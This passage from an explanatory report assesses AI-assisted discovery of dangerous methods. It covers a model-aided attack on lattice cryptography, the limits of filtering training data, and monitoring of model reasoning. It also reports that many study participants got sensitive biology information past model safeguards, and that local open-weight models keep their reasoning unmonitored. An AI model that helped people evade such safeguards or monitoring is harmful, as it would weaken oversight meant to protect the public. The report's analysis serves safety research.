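The O leaves out constant factors in the exponent. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps when n is 256 and 2⁸¹ when n is 512. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less security against the new attack than cryptographers had believed.

This illustration leaves out factors that are enormous in practice. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards based on structured lattices. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already far beyond practical reach. The attack's advantage also depends on n growing, but the standards keep n fixed at 256 and increase security by adding components.

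CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, and recommended that organizations continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But it expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It also considers Anthropic's other results meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

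The attack is a potentially harmful method that nobody had published and that a model helped to find, but it currently gives an attacker no uplift. The same is true of two findings in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other attacks a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affects systems in use. Models can evidently make original discoveries in this field, but an original discovery may be far from one that can do damage.

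### Why cheap tests matter

In computer security, a model can learn from its own failures, because it can try an idea on a test network and often find out within minutes whether it worked. In cryptography, a proof can establish how an attack would perform on a quantum computer that nobody has built. Feedback is usually slower in biology, because researchers have to wait for living things to grow.

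A poor sense of which ideas to try matters much more when each test is slow. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one idea in 1,000 works and nobody can tell in advance which. A researcher would have to test about 2,300 ideas for a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. At one minute and $1 per test, this would take 38 hours and $2,300. At one month and $10,000 per test, it would take 192 years and $23 million. Running many tests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

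AISI's result is therefore weak evidence that the same models could invent a biological weapon. A long list of plausible ideas is little help to someone who can't test them. But the delay comes from testing, so it would shrink if tests became cheaper or models became much better at predicting which ideas would work.

### Whether filtering training data is enough

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it before training. This looks more promising because models have difficulty combining separately learned facts. If a model can't combine the harmless facts that remain, developers need to remove only the documents that combine them.

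In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of such filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The models trained without this text knew much less about the subject but did about as well on unrelated tests. They were also much harder to retrain on dangerous material than models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

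But when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed the facts without removing the ability to reason about them. A search tool can supply the same facts if they are available online.

Suppose 100 documents contain a dangerous fact, and a filter on the training data catches each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is 63%. This may matter little for what the model stores, because models learn poorly from a fact they see only once or twice. But a model with a search engine may need only a single copy on the web, which filtering the training data does not remove.

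A model might also infer something its developers had removed from its training data if enough of the remaining text pointed to it, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed city. Combining two isolated facts is harder, but leading models have become much better at it for well-known facts, so a filter that relies on models failing at this will probably become less effective with each generation.

Filtering is also weak against new methods, because no existing document describes them for a developer to remove. A model would have to derive them from ordinary science. The attack on lattices, for example, exploits algebraic structure that cryptographers study openly. A developer could hardly prevent such attacks by filtering without removing much of the mathematics of encryption. Filtering is therefore most useful when the danger lies in specific, rarely published information and the user has neither the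 documents nor a search tool that can find them.

### How much depends on knowing what to ask

The limit on latent composition gives very little protection against someone who knows what to ask. An expert who suspects two findings are relevant to each other can put both in the prompt and ask the model to reason about them step by step. The most skilled people, who could do the most with a correct answer, are also the most likely to ask good questions.

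A beginner is in a different position, at least in biology, because a search tool doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to search for. A model that makes useful connections only when prompted won't make up for that. AI's limited ability to choose which facts to combine may therefore reduce uplift for beginners. This ability is separate from latent composition, and either could improve without the other. AISI's test suggests that the limit is already weaker where a model can pursue a goal by itself and get quick results from each attempt.

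The need for written reasoning may still help by giving companies text to monitor. A model that has to write out its steps or send queries to a search engine produces such text, while a model that could combine many facts inside the network would produce less. Monitoring works only if the company can see the text and recognize what is dangerous in it. In the on-screen biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards, and a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can keep its reasoning entirely private.
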